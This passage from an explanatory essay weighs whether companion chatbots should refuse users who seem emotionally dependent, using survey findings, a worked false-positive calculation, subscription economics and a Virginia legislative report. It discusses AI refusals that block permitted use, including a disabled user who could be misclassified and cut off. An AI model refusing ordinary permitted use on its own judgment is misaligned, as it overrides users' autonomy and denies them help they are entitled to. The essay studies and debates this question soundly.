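The main argument for intervening without a user's request is that voluntary limits miss many of the people who most need them. Gamblers decline limits or set them too high, and HabitLab's long-term users mostly ended up choosing no obstacle. Age limits don't solve this, because adults are harmed too. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, found documented emotional harms in both adults and minors, although it says there is little evidence so far that particular design features cause them across the population.

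People can also come to approve of a refusal that made them angry. The man who felt he was losing a friend later thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. In the survey by Tang and colleagues, users and professionals rated refusals as slightly harmful in the short term (3.49 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful) and roughly neutral in the long term (4.07). Respondents were judging example scenarios, so the ratings don't measure how refusals affected anyone.

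The argument against refusals is partly that they limit users' autonomy and partly that the system knows too little about users' lives. One woman in the same study manages a disability by talking to chatbots, which saves her limited energy for the people she is able to see. She said that without ChatGPT she would be "more alone and more sad". A system that looked only at her hours or her affectionate messages could easily classify her as dependent, and a refusal would take away something that helps her see other people.

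Such mistakes could be common even with a good detector. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be 1,500 people in a million. If a detector found 80% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1,200 attached users and 9,985 others, so about eight in nine refusals would go to people who weren't attached. And some of the 1,200 would presumably be happy with the attachment.

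To work as a cooling-off period, a refusal has to be firm enough that the user can't get around it by rewording the request. A firm refusal is the most likely to stop a compulsive user, but it also does the most damage when the system has misjudged someone. A gentle suggestion does little harm in that case because the user can ignore it.

For adults, this favours limits that people choose, or that a company turns on by default and lets them change after a delay. JCOTS recommends defaults with options that accommodate users' preferences. Such a default would reach people who never open the settings, and the chatbot wouldn't have to judge who is too attached. It still wouldn't help people who turn it off in advance because they don't think they have a problem.

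Users also need to know about the limits before they depend on the chatbot. Both users and professionals in the interviews wanted companies to explain a chatbot's limits early, and one user asked for something as close as possible to informed consent. An early explanation would at least keep the companion from seeming to have changed its mind about someone, though it wouldn't give users a choice. It might also make users less suspicious of the company's motives. They can't tell whether a refusal is meant to help them, avoid a lawsuit or save computing costs, and one interviewee said that hard refusals come across as corporate.

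### What does a company lose by refusing alone?

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI companies have no clear incentive to encourage people to disengage, because disengagement reduces traffic and potentially income. They note that some developers already let models end conversations to protect the AI's supposed welfare, but haven't introduced similar measures to protect users. Kireyev likewise says refusals give customers a reason to leave companion and role-play apps, many of which rent a model from another company and can't adjust how often it refuses.

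The cost of limiting heavy use depends on how a company makes money. If it sells advertising, it loses income for every hour a heavy user spends elsewhere. If it charges a flat subscription, heavy users cost more to serve, so limiting their use could increase profit. In an invented example, a customer pays $20 a month and uses $16 of computing, leaving the company $4. If a limit halves their use, the company keeps $12, so it earns more overall as long as more than a third of these customers stay.

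However, customers who leave may take the same conversations to a company that doesn't refuse, in which case the cautious company would lose revenue to its rival. A rule covering every provider would remove much of that disadvantage. JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments have been largely ineffective.

A cooling-off period would be easier to regulate than a refusal. A regulator can check whether an app stopped for 15 minutes after two hours of use. To check whether a chatbot correctly refused people who were relying on it too much, the regulator would have to read private conversations and define "too much". JCOTS advises lawmakers to target design features rather than content, which also supports using timers, default settings and easier ways to leave.
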